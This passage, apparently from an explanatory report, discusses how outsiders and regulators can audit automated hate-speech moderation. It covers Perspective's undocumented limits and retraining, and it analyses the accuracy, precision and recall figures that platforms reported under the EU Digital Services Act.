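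Using another LLM as the judge is cheaper, but it risks the same circularity that arose when researchers used Perspective's scores both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes was marked correct when it repeated them.

### What an outsider can test

Anyone can run the repeats, rewordings and swaps on a moderation endpoint, but social media platforms rarely allow such tests, and posting hateful test messages there could harm real users. Before auditing Twitch, Shukla and colleagues checked whether 43 large platforms would let them post without an audience and adjust the moderation tools. Only Reddit and Twitch did. Twitch repeatedly banned their accounts, probably through its fraud defences, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to send about 300,000 messages.

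An endpoint is easier to test, but its verdict may not match the platform's final decision. The platform might set its own threshold, add a list of banned words or send some flagged posts to human reviewers. An auditor who tests only the endpoint can't tell which of these components removed a post.

Careful testing can still reveal undocumented behaviour. Perspective, for example, scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation left out. An auditor can check for such a limit by moving an insult from the beginning of a long post to the end.

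To answer other questions, auditors need records that only the platform has. Its logs show how often the system flags real posts, which users lose posts and how many appeals succeed. To find out where a pattern came from, auditors need the training data and annotation records. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Anyone could measure that gap, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders couldn't trace such disparities to the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. Tests that change a model's internal state, like those on harm words, require access to its weights.

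### Results that nobody can repeat

Access to a closed system can end, and the system can change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, and 140 used it to measure online discussion, filter training data or evaluate LLMs. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a full list of changes or letting users choose a version.

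When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A researcher who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken Perspective's update for an improvement in the model.

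When Jigsaw closes Perspective at the end of 2026, no one will be able to repeat the old experiments. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which gives later systems a fixed baseline for comparison. But the archive can't score new text, so an auditor who swaps an identity term in one of those texts will find a score only if the archive already contains the edited version.

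They recommend that new projects use open-weight models with clearly identified versions. This suits researchers who need a measuring tool, because they can keep a copy of the model. It doesn't help someone studying how a particular platform treats its users, since that platform may well use a closed system. In that case the auditor should save every input, raw output, date and setting, and resend a fixed set of sentences at regular intervals. Sentences that score near the threshold are the most sensitive to model updates.

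### What EU law requires platforms to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms publish some of the information that outsiders can't collect themselves. All but small platforms must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and give these indicators for each official EU language in which they use automation.

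Since July 2025, platforms have had to follow a common template that asks for accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight large platforms under the new rules. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest provided no breakdown by language.

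The overall figures look impressive, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested items broke the rules. If a platform calculated accuracy (*A*), precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) on one sample, that share can be worked out. The missed violations and the wrongly flagged items together make up all the errors, 1 − *A*, so the share of violating items is

$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{(1 - R) + R(1 - P)/P}$$

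The last column applies this formula, with ranges where the published figures are rounded:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
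| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 95–98% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |

YouTube's accuracy of 99 percent is nearly meaningless, because a system that flagged nothing would do about as well. YouTube's recall implies that its automation caught roughly one violation in 670, though it reported a recall of 0.9996 for ads, which it listed separately. TikTok's figures suggest that its sample was almost entirely violations. If X's implied error rates held in a sample where only 1 percent of posts broke the rules, its precision would fall from 99.8 to about 63 percent. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one sample, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 0.88. It may have averaged figures from different countries.

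These calculations would be wrong if other platforms also combined several samples. The reports cover all kinds of violations, not just hate speech. Even so, these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the platforms.

The deeper problem, according to Agarwal and colleagues, is that the Act doesn't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions not reversed on appeal, then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. The Act also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform can report a poor figure without having missed one.

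They propose using successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. At least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, unless the platform granted some appeals by mistake. More than a third of the reversals would have to be mistakes to bring the rate down to 3 percent. The count can't show discrimination, and because many users never appeal, a low count doesn't show that a system works well.

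Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. People are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong, so this isn't the error rate for all moderation. The Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from fully automating them.

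### Statements of reasons, audits and researcher access

When a platform removes or restricts a post, the Act requires it to tell the user which rule it applied, why the post breaks that rule, and whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible. The Act doesn't require the platform to say which words changed the verdict, and a fluent rationale from an LLM might satisfy the Act without accurately describing how the model reached its verdict.

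Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. So far, the database is a poor guide to how much moderation is automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly.

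Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors access to internal data, staff and testing environments, which outside researchers almost never have. Auditors choose their own samples, and must consider minorities and vulnerable groups where appropriate. But they don't have to test an algorithm directly unless they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary. Otherwise they can rely on analysing information, much of it from the platform.

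The auditor then gives a positive or negative conclusion on each legal duty. For the duty to report accuracy, the auditor checks that the published figures contain no material errors or omissions. A platform with very low recall could therefore pass by reporting it correctly. The Act also requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively and with regard for fundamental rights. An auditor could use identity swaps to test that, but neither text prescribes such a test.

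Comparing an audit with a platform's other disclosures doesn't measure errors either. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compares Instagram's transparency reports, its entries in the database, its risk assessment and its independent audit. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the study treats contradictions between them as reasons to investigate, not as evidence of how many verdicts were wrong.

Platforms must publish their audit reports within three months of receiving them, but may remove confidential information. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and how well platforms reduce them. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask to change a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. For hate speech, the most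 useful request would be a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts, with the score and model version for each, because outsiders can't estimate recall on real posts without seeing posts the system left up.
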